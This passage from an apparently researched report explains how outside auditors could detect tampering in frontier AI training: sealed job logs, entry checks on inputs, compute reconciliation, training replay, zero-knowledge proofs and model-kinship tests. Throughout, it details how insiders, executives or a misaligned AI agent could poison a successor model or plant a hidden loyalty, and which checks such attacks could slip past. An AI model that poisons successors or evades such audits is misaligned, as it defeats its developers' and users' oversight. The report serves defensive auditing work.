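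Outsiders can also repeat the same questions over time, as in the April 2025 tests described by The Decoder. In those tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. The tests could not show which, if either, had happened, and a chatbot that reads live posts may change its answers for innocent reasons. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call, reported by The Decoder, for more openness about these other controls.

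## Catching undeclared inputs without registering experiments in advance

A developer can apply a hotfix before the auditor checks it because repairs are urgent. Checking afterwards also suits experiments, because researchers starting one rarely know whether anything from it will reach a released model. The alternative is *pre-registration*, in which the developer records every experiment with an outside party before running it.

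### What pre-registration would achieve and cost

Clinical trials are the best-known example of registering experiments in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Registration makes it harder for a sponsor to hide a trial that went badly, because outsiders know that the trial exists. It also lets readers check whether the researchers changed the outcome they had planned to measure.

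Pre-registration would help auditors of AI models mainly by creating a list of experiments that nobody could shorten later, and by forcing an insider planning a poisoned run to lie about it in advance to someone outside the company. Auditors looking for tampering have much less need to know what researchers planned to measure, because they are checking what a run contributed to the release, and researchers can change their minds about what to measure without harming anyone.

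A clinical trial takes months to plan, so the registration form adds little work. If the example developer ran its 3,000 experiments over a year, it would start 12 every working day. At half an hour each, the forms would take 1,500 hours, which a frontier company could manage. Waiting for an outsider to accept each form and revealing plans to that outsider would both be bigger burdens. Many forms would also be wrong by the end of the run, because researchers often change the settings after seeing early results.

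AI agents that launch experiments themselves make pre-registration even less practical. The non-profit frontier-model evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. An agent adjusting a training recipe can start a small run, read the result and start another without waiting for a person. If agents ran 100 times as many experiments as in the example, there would be 1,200 each working day. The agents launching the jobs could fill in the forms, but an outside reviewer spending five minutes on each would need 100 hours a day and would learn little from them that software couldn't record automatically.

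The insider may even be an AI agent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Such a model could write a harmless-looking form as easily as a dishonest employee.

### Logging, experimenting, checking and inspecting

The alternative has four steps:

1. **Software logs every job.** Each one gets an entry in the sealed log as soon as it starts, including the jobs that AI agents launch.
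2. **Researchers and agents experiment freely.** They need no approval, but their results go into research storage that declared runs cannot read directly.
3. **An entry check guards each declared run.** It refuses any weights, data or teacher signal that lacks a traceable record.
4. **The auditor inspects later.** An incident, a mismatch or a random draw can lead the auditor to open a log entry and ask for the files behind it.

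One standard way to seal the log is to give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint*ₙ* = *H*(entry*ₙ*, fingerprint*ₙ*₋₁)

Here *H* is a public function that turns any input into a 32-byte code. If somebody alters entry 400, its fingerprint and every later one change. Suppose the software sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour. After a year that party would hold about 280 kilobytes and know nothing about the experiments' content. But nobody could rewrite an entry more than an hour old without causing a mismatch.

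This gives the auditor most of the benefit of trial registration, because the entry exists before there are results to hide. But the auditor cannot tell from the seal whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether every job has one.

The entry check works like this:

```
for each input that a declared run asks to use:
    calculate its fingerprint
    find a signed record with the same fingerprint
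    if there is no record:
        refuse the input and alert the auditor
    if a run produced it:
        find that run in the sealed log
        add the run to the list of ancestors
    if it came from a person or an outside source:
        require two named people to approve it
```

When a teacher model supplies probabilities during training, they don't yet exist as a file that the software could check, so it would check the teacher's weights and instructions before the teacher starts.

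Suppose an experimental model writes 50,000 coding problems, and a colleague adds them to the distillation data six weeks later. The entry check finds the signed record and adds the experiment to the list of ancestors. If an insider has edited 200 of the problems in the meantime, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check rejects the file. If the insider tampered with the experimental model before it wrote the problems, the file passes, but the auditor now has to examine the run that produced it. The check ensures that everything it admits has a history someone can investigate, but it doesn't test whether the content is safe.

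The check covers far fewer items than a register of experiments would, and it doesn't include abandoned experiments. The example model's declared runs and merge have 67 links in total, not counting anything that the larger teacher or the forty data-writing experiments drew on.

Inputs said to come from people are the weakest point. An insider could paste in a model's output and say a person wrote it. Since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, even a small amount of falsely labeled text could matter. The developer should keep this category small and show the second approver evidence of how the author produced the text.

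### What software provenance offers

Software companies have faced a similar problem for years. A program combines code from many sources, and a customer who receives the finished file can't easily tell whether someone altered it along the way. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google addresses this with *provenance*, a signed record of what went into a file and how it was built.

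Google built Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg manages its production computers) to guard against insiders. No employee can change production code alone. Several people review each change, and an approved system builds the program and creates the provenance in a way that exposes later alterations. In 2021 Google published a version for other organisations, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's first build level requires provenance to exist. The second requires a hosted service to create and sign it, and the third requires that service to be protected against forgery by its users.

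The third level is the useful one here. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it requires the program that creates the provenance to run where the person who started the build can't control it. An entry check needs the same separation, or an insider could train a model and then sign a false history for it.

The paper also comes close to proposing an entry check. According to the paper, once an organisation has provenance for each step, software can automatically decide whether a model is acceptable for training another one. This would catch a bad input before an expensive run rather than at launch. In 2024 Google was still extending SLSA to its models, starting with a signed record that ties each model to the account that trained it. The paper therefore better supports the claim that the parts exist than the claim that anyone has made them work together at frontier scale.

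There are three ways to collect the records:

- **Logging in the training libraries.** The code that reads data and saves checkpoints records each use. This gives clear records but misses files that a job reads some other way.
- **Mining infrastructure logs.** Low-level logs cover every file access, but it is often hard to match them to particular models and datasets.
- **A sandbox.** Each job lists its inputs and outputs in advance, and the system blocks everything else. This is the strongest option, but it requires every team to run its jobs that way.

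A developer could use the sandbox for the declared runs and search infrastructure logs for the other experiments. Researchers could then improvise freely, and the strict rule would still apply where it matters.

Training is harder to secure than an ordinary software build. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that teams often adjust a run by hand without recording the changes in a central file. Because runs are expensive, many training libraries let people "sideload" new data or code into a job that is already running. An entry check must therefore cover these later additions as well as the inputs present at the start. Long jobs also stop and restart, and an attacker could make one resume from a corrupted checkpoint. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint to prevent this, but the feature is off by default because signing such large files can cause delays.

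Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how finely to record data. A developer could record a dataset's name, or a fingerprint for every document in it. For the example's 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data, at about 1,000 tokens per document, fingerprinting every document would produce 30 billion fingerprints. These would fill about one terabyte, half as much as the model's weights. The developer can combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single fingerprint represents the whole dataset (a structure called a Merkle tree). Proving that a particular document was in the dataset then takes about 35 fingerprints, or roughly a kilobyte. The storage and proofs are small enough to make the finer record the better choice.

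### The odds of finding a bad run by inspection

An auditor might hope to manage without an entry check by inspecting experiments at random. If *b* of *N* experiments are bad and the auditor inspects *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵇ

The table applies this to the example's 3,000 experiments and assumes that the auditor always recognises a bad one.

| Bad experiments | Chance of finding one in 150 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance |
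|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,850 |
| 10 | 40% | About 780 |
| 100 | More than 99% | About 90 |

An insider may need only one bad experiment. The chance of catching it would be 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent if the auditor overlooked the problem half the time. A 5 per cent risk might still deter an employee who could lose a career over it, but probably not a foreign government willing to lose an agent.

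Choosing which experiments to inspect raises the chance of finding a bad one. Suppose software flags 300 unusual experiments, such as those that read a teacher's weights without an obvious reason, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the bad one is among them. The same 150 inspections would cover half of the flagged experiments and find the bad one 40 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent is only an assumption, though, and an insider who knows the flagging rules can try to avoid being flagged.

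The entry check has to catch most undeclared inputs because it examines every input, while random inspections examine only a sample. If the check stopped 90 per cent of undeclared inputs, adding 150 random inspections would raise the total to 90.5 per cent. Improving the check to 95 per cent would stop ten times as many additional inputs.

Inspections are more useful for keeping the log accurate. An auditor who opens an entry can compare its description with the code, data and weights, and may find that a team routinely mislabels its jobs. This requires the developer to keep the files for a while. If each experiment produced a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, all 3,000 would fill 42 terabytes. At the $20 per terabyte a month assumed earlier, storing them for a year would cost about $10,000. Storing 100 times as many would cost about $1 million, and the developer might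 reasonably keep only a sample. Baker and colleagues suggest that stored files may also deter tampering that today's tests would miss, because better tests could reveal it later.

### Comparing computing power with the records

The entry check doesn't show whether the log is complete. *Compute reconciliation* helps by comparing the work a company's chips did with the work its records account for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the idea for treaties that limit large training runs. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the data centre shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to have violated the treaty.

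Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the comparison. In the simplest, the verifier counts the hours for which chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared runs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

Assume the example developer has 50,000 research chips, which provide 438 million chip-hours a year. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The declared runs reach 40 per cent of that speed, and the experiments reach 10 per cent. The larger teacher took twice as much compute as the example model's pretraining.

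| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Larger teacher | 250 |
| Pretraining | 125 |
| Mid-training, specialists and distillation | 14.6 |
| 3,000 logged experiments | 3.5 |
| Recorded idle time and repairs | 30 |
| Unexplained | 14.9 |

About 3.4 per cent of the total is unexplained. The developer could not have hidden a second pretraining run in that amount, but it could have hidden about 70 specialist teachers. A secret fine-tune on ten million tokens would take only 42 chip-hours, or about 12 minutes on 200 chips, so the unexplained part could hold more than 350,000 such fine-tunes.

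Narrowing the gap is difficult because the share of peak speed that the chips reach is uncertain. According to Baker and colleagues, it can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. If the example's pretraining reached 41 per cent of peak speed, it took three million fewer chip-hours than the table shows, enough for another 73,000 secret fine-tunes.

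A verifier can assume a high share so that nobody gains hidden capacity by running more efficiently than expected. But an honest developer may then fail the test. If the verifier assumed 50 per cent when pretraining had reached only 40, it would treat 25 million legitimately used chip-hours as unexplained.

Another of the three methods replaces the efficiency estimate with physical measurements. The verifier records signals such as each server's power use over time and checks whether they fit the declared work. Meters on individual servers could reveal 200 chips working for 12 minutes with no log entry. The insider could respond by logging the fine-tune as an ordinary experiment, since one fine-tune may draw power much like another. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people might fake these signals and say the methods still need substantial research.

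The insider could also rent chips elsewhere. At $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tune would cost about $125, although it would be hard to copy two terabytes of weights out of the company unnoticed. Reconciliation would not detect the run, but the altered weights would still have to pass the entry check when the insider brought them back.

### A precedent in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to monitor research without approving every experiment. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in the states that accept it.

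A state under the protocol gives the IAEA a general description of its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material. Basic science is exempt. The state updates the declaration every year. Inspectors are not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but they can ask for access when they have a question or find an inconsistency, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The state can arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets.

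An AI developer could do something similar by giving the auditor a short quarterly description of each research programme, with the number of runs and the people in charge. The auditor could open the relevant part of the sealed log within a day of raising a specific question. Baker and colleagues also borrow an arrangement from the IAEA in which inspectors would read monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

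The comparison is weaker on evidence and enforcement. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of material by swabbing surfaces long after its removal. An AI auditor has no equally dependable way to find traces of a deleted run, although tests on the weights may help. The IAEA can also report a state to the UN Security Council, whereas a private auditor can do little more than withhold an attestation.

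### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it, including compute and training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does.

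*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes, in Ukrainian, the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The terms give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

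For METR's report on research acceleration, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. A tampering audit could work on similar terms, since customers need the verdict and its level of confidence more than the training recipe. But customers would have to rely on the auditor's judgement and could do little to check it.

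OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors.

| Assessor | Announced work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably a further test of its monitoring systems |
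| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Examining models' internal workings to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length and aims of its pilot, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the same details for its own, shorter pilot. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

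That last rule would be awkward in a tampering audit if an engineer told the assessor about a suspicious run and the company then declined to attest to it. Apollo may disclose such a refusal, which offers some protection. A sealed log would be better, because the assessor could use it to verify independently that the run took place.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot in ways that may prevent a definite finding.

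These assessors are mainly looking for misaligned behaviour, and none has announced that it will trace every ancestor of a release. METR may set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and records of the model's attempts. But in the example, that run might produce only one of the ten specialist teachers, and the assessor would not see the other nine. Anthropic's stated commitment is broader, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models.

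### If executives control the logs

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The ban on vetoes addresses part of the criticism but doesn't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

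The same weakness affects every control in this section if the company's leaders are the ones planting a loyalty.

| Control | What executives could do | What could limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Order staff to leave out a job or describe it falsely | Outsiders hold the earlier fingerprints, and would notice if new ones stopped arriving |
| Entry check | Order an exception or replace the software | The auditor holds one of two keys needed to change it |
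| Compute reconciliation | Use chips that the auditor doesn't know about | Chip suppliers and cloud companies have their own records |
| Outside assessors | Restrict or end their access | The contract lets assessors tell the public at once |

Sending fingerprints of the log outside the company makes past entries hard to erase, but it doesn't stop executives from falsifying future ones. To prevent that, someone outside the company, such as an auditor, must control part of the system that writes new entries and lets inputs through. If changing the software required the auditor's key as well as the company's, the company could change it only with the auditor's agreement or by visibly breaking the arrangement.

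An outside custodian with the full log would be a target for spies. The developer could encrypt the log and divide the key among, say, five holders, including the auditor, a regulator and the board, so that any three could open it. No holder could read it alone, and the developer could not block an investigation by refusing to take part.

An internal audit team offers less protection. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team that reports directly to the board and can examine logging and access controls continuously. Such a team could catch an engineer or a middle manager. But the paper cites doubts about whether it can stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders, and it would be little help if the chief executive also controlled the board. Brundage and colleagues would give full, unredacted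 audit reports to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, whose copy is essential when executives are among the suspects.

Whistleblowers matter most in this situation because executives need other people's help. If each person who knows about the tampering has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent when three people know and 64 per cent when 20 do. Logs, meters and keys therefore help even when they can't stop a determined executive, because getting round them means involving more people. Executives can reduce the risk of being reported by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little.

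Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit a building the auditor controls and read the parts of the declaration about their own work, so that the auditor can learn even from employees who don't know anything is wrong. An engineer who helped train the coding teacher might notice that one of its fine-tunes was missing. Every visit would be the same length, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something.

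Paying whistleblowers can also help. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers, who can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to. Baker and colleagues would reward only claims that someone can confirm independently, to discourage false accusations. Legal protection for AI staff is incomplete. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it may not cover an engineer who maintains the training logs.

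## Testing whether a checkpoint descends from its declared ancestors

A sealed log can show when software wrote an entry, but not whether the entry was true. The weights are separate evidence, because each checkpoint results from running the training code on the data, starting from the previous checkpoint. An auditor who has the code, the data and the previous checkpoint can repeat part of the training and see whether the result matches the checkpoint the developer declared.

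A match shows that the record fits the weights, but the recorded inputs may still have been tampered with. If an insider poisoned the example model's coding teacher, and the developer honestly declared the teacher and everything it supplied, a replay of the distillation run would match perfectly and reproduce the poisoning.

### Training transcripts and replay

The idea of auditing a model this way comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which introduced the training transcript, a record of a run's settings, data and checkpoints. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing who had trained a model. An audit is harder than an ownership dispute because a dishonest developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost.

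Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a piece of the weights in their memory. This would limit forgery because the transcript would have to match evidence the developer didn't choose. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such logging as medium, one to five years away.

Choi and colleagues turned the idea into a working protocol. After replaying the segment between two checkpoints, the auditor calculates

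reproduction error = |replayed − declared| ÷ average of |replayed − start| and |declared − start|

where |*A* − *B*| is the distance between two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). If both versions moved 10 units from the starting checkpoint and finished 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 per cent. Honest reruns differ slightly, so the auditor repeats a segment several times to see how much error to tolerate.

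Replaying every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor must choose which ones to replay. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly predicts text better after training on it. For each segment, the auditor compares the model's prediction error on a sample of the declared text with its error on held-out text. The gap should jump at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The auditor also looks for sudden changes in the weights, then replays the suspicious segments and some random ones.

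The main experiments used the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Other experiments used Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

| False or incomplete transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | Caught: the weights jump, and the model has no memory of the text before the join |
| Invented checkpoints that smooth over the jump | Caught: the model shows no fresh memory of the declared text |
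| Declared data left out of training | Memory tests flagged even small omissions, except in the smallest model |
| Undeclared data making up 5 or 50 per cent of one segment | Memory tests missed it; the weights moved unusually far, and replay exposed it |
| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | Likely to escape |
| A backdoor from a few samples or a small edit to the weights | Not covered |

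The missed cases matter most for tampering. One GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5 per cent addition was about 25 million tokens. In other experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant simple backdoors, and they would make up only 0.06 per cent of such a segment.

The protocol also excludes reinforcement learning. To guard against forged histories, the protocol calculates the random seed from the full dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates most of the data during training.

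### Making replay more exact

Reruns differ because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it adds the 1 last. Graphics processors add thousands of partial results in whatever order they arrive. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct rerun on other hardware may not match the original bit for bit.

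Developers can force additions to run in a fixed order, but this used to slow training considerably. *DASH* (2026) reports a speed loss of up to 37.9 per cent in one compute-intensive step, calculating adjustments for the model's attention layers, and makes that step up to 1.28 times faster with better scheduling. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order by rounding the partial results to whole numbers on a grid fixed in advance, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. The method was 1.05 times as fast as the quickest ordinary version on an H100 chip.

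That removes one source of variation, but a large run has others, including the messages chips exchange. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the total overhead of exact repeatability at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. If the developer splits individual layers across chips, as is common for larger models, existing deterministic settings can reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

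Replaying a reinforcement learning run also requires repeatable text generation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early method reduced generation speed by about 61.5 per cent. The SGLang team, which develops software for running models, cut that loss to about 34 per cent and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. An auditor can therefore replay a run that uses this method, but Choi and colleagues' safeguard against forged histories doesn't apply to it.

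If training is exactly repeatable, the auditor no longer needs a tolerance. Replaying a segment with compatible hardware and software should then give a different result from the original run if even one undeclared document was used in that segment.

Where exact repeatability is impractical, auditors can measure the variation between honest runs more carefully. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients at the end of each segment instead of the weights. It measured the normal variation across ten types of graphics processor, and its limits rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest segments under fixed settings. Reusing limits from one dataset on another raised the worst rate of these false rejections to 1.1 per cent.

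In the next experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of the test altered updates to change 100 chosen predictions, making each alteration as large as the test allowed. The table shows how many predictions changed in Qwen3-4B for different gaps between saved checkpoints.

| Check | 1 step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between final weights | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| Difference in gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% |

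Even when training is reported honestly, small differences build up over a long segment, so a test based on distance has to allow larger differences. Checking 5 per cent of the 2,000-step segments with a five-member committee added 14.3 per cent to the computation. But the experiments mostly trained small parts of existing models, about 25 million parameters in the test that measured this overhead, and they excluded attacks on the optimizer's state.

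### Which segments to replay

The developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. In SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, the scientist publishes a fingerprint of a batch of checkpoints before a random number from an outside source selects some of them. The scientist can then delete the rest to save storage, but a frontier developer should keep more checkpoints for later audits.

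Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the selection much finer. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. On a 2-billion-parameter model, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. The system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts known to poison a model.

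Those tests spread the false data evenly through training. If *k* updates are false and the auditor replays 1 per cent of all updates, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

The chance of detection is 95 per cent for 300 false updates but only 1 per cent for one. A single update in a run like Olmo 3's uses about eight million tokens, so all 250 poisoned documents would easily fit in it. Nobody has shown that putting them all in one update would work as well as scattering them, but an auditor shouldn't assume that an insider would spread them out.

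The faster version of the system also assumes that nobody can copy or alter the program that signs the records. This is a strong assumption when the suspect may be an engineer who controls the machines, so the program needs the same separation from the training team as the entry check.

### What it took to rebuild part of OLMo 2

Shavit's transcript is a short list, but using one is laborious even when the original developer has published nearly everything. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the official 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. To measure the effect of individual documents, they replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens with their own documents and kept the other data identical and in the same order.

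They needed the starting weights and optimizer state, all 576 data files, the random seed, the exact version of the training code and the rule that the code used to shuffle the data. They checked fingerprints of the files before training and again before each restart. Even so, the two runs didn't use the same machinery:

| | Official run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 256 | 16 |
| Sequences per processor in each update | 2 | 32 |
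| Attention software | PyTorch's standard version | FlashAttention |
| Compiled for speed | Yes | No |

Both runs processed 512 sequences per update, but these differences change the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. Because Banaei and colleagues also deliberately changed the data, their study doesn't show how closely a faithful replay would have matched.

They also found that the written settings weren't always the ones used. The configuration file gave one term in the training objective a multiplier of 10⁻⁵, but the code used 10⁻⁴ instead. For the reinforcement learning stages, the institute's experiment names gave learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while its published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor who trusted the configuration file and wrote new code from it would have failed to reproduce an honest run. The transcript therefore has to include the code that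 ran, and an auditor who finds a mismatch should look for ordinary mistakes before alleging tampering.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires the developer to show somebody its data, code and weights, or at least load them onto a cluster that both sides trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every training update was correct from proofs that training had some particular property, and the two require very different amounts of computation.

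*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that pace, even for this small classifier, it would take nearly 20 years to prove 690,000 updates, as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining.

Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving a narrower claim. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof shows that the developer didn't swap the checkpoint after seeing the text, but it doesn't show how the checkpoint was trained. A secretly loyal model could pass by predicting ordinary text well.

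Proofs of every update are closer to practical use for small fine-tunes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which needs about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA update on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a hotfix of 100 updates would take about seven hours, well within the 72-hour deadline set earlier for declaring it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs tied to a fixed dataset, which fail if somebody swaps in an unapproved sample or skips an update.

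For full pretraining, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, and a device controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between machines. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to training costs and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It therefore leaves out much of current frontier practice.

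### Inferring kinship from weights and outputs

If the transcript is missing, an auditor can still look for signs that two models are related. One method relies on the order of a network's internal units, which is arbitrary because rearranging the units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. Two runs from separate random starts would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's arrangement.

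The auditor scores how well the units of two models match position by position, then shuffles one model's units many times and scores each shuffled version:

*p* = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the original, *p* is 0.001. For models with independent random starts, a result that low has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, whatever data their developers used. Zhu and colleagues published tests of this kind in 2025 and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models, including fine-tuned ones. Someone could hide a relationship by rearranging one model's units before the test. A second test from Zhu and colleagues first matches up similar units, but it doesn't have the same exact guarantee on false alarms.

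Such a test could expose a developer who claims to have started from random weights but secretly started from another company's model. It is much less useful inside one company. In the example, the student and all ten specialists descend from the same base, so an undeclared fine-tune of that base would appear related to them, just as the declared models do.

Distances between weights can help reconstruct the family tree. Suppose each specialist moved a distance *d* from the shared checkpoint, in unrelated directions. Any two specialists would be about 1.4*d* apart, so each would be closer to the shared checkpoint than to the other specialists. Software that links each model to its nearest neighbours would recover the right shape. But distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. A merged model also has several parents, which a simple tree can't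 represent. Long further training makes the links harder to recognise, because a descendant may end up far from its parent.

A model's memory of its training data can supply the missing order, since models tend to remember recent text best, but it is weak evidence about any single document. Banaei and colleagues inserted 4,832 previously unseen documents into training once each and compared the resulting model with the official run, a near-ideal reference. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, the basic test caught 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones and an improved version caught 8.8 per cent. Groups of documents were much easier to detect, with 13 matched pairs of used and unused documents giving an 80 per cent chance of detection. After the full post-training recipe, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

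The group test can also give false positives when it compares different kinds of documents. Training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers it had never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For a fair comparison, an auditor needs documents of the same kind that were not used in training.

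Distillation is harder still to detect, because the student may share no weights with its teacher. If the student had its own random start, a correct independence test would show the two models as unrelated. Their answers might be similar, but so might those of two models trained on the same public text. In experiments by Su and colleagues, an attacker could change 64 per cent of the chosen predictions while passing a test that compared the model's behaviour with that of six honest copies, and 86 per cent while passing a memory-based test. These experiments involved altered updates, not hidden teachers, but they are a reason not to treat similar behaviour as proof of honest training. Only complete records of the student's inputs can rule out an undeclared teacher.

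### Finding where behaviour changed

*Model diffing* means comparing two versions of a model to find out what training changed. An auditor can give successive checkpoints the same questions, or compare their weights and internal calculations, and look for a change that the declared data doesn't explain. Testing 1,200 checkpoints of the example model on a million tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/75,000 of its pretraining compute.

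The OLMo 2 study shows why intermediate checkpoints are worth testing. Banaei and colleagues compared their run with the official one at 24 matching points. The inserted documents had almost no effect until the model trained on them, after which their effect jumped and then gradually faded. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their peak measured effect by the end. An auditor who tested only the final model would have had a much weaker effect to detect and no evidence of when it began.

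The inserted documents were ordinary text, and the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor searching for a secret loyalty usually won't know its beneficiary or trigger, and audits that examine only a model's answers have missed narrow loyalties.

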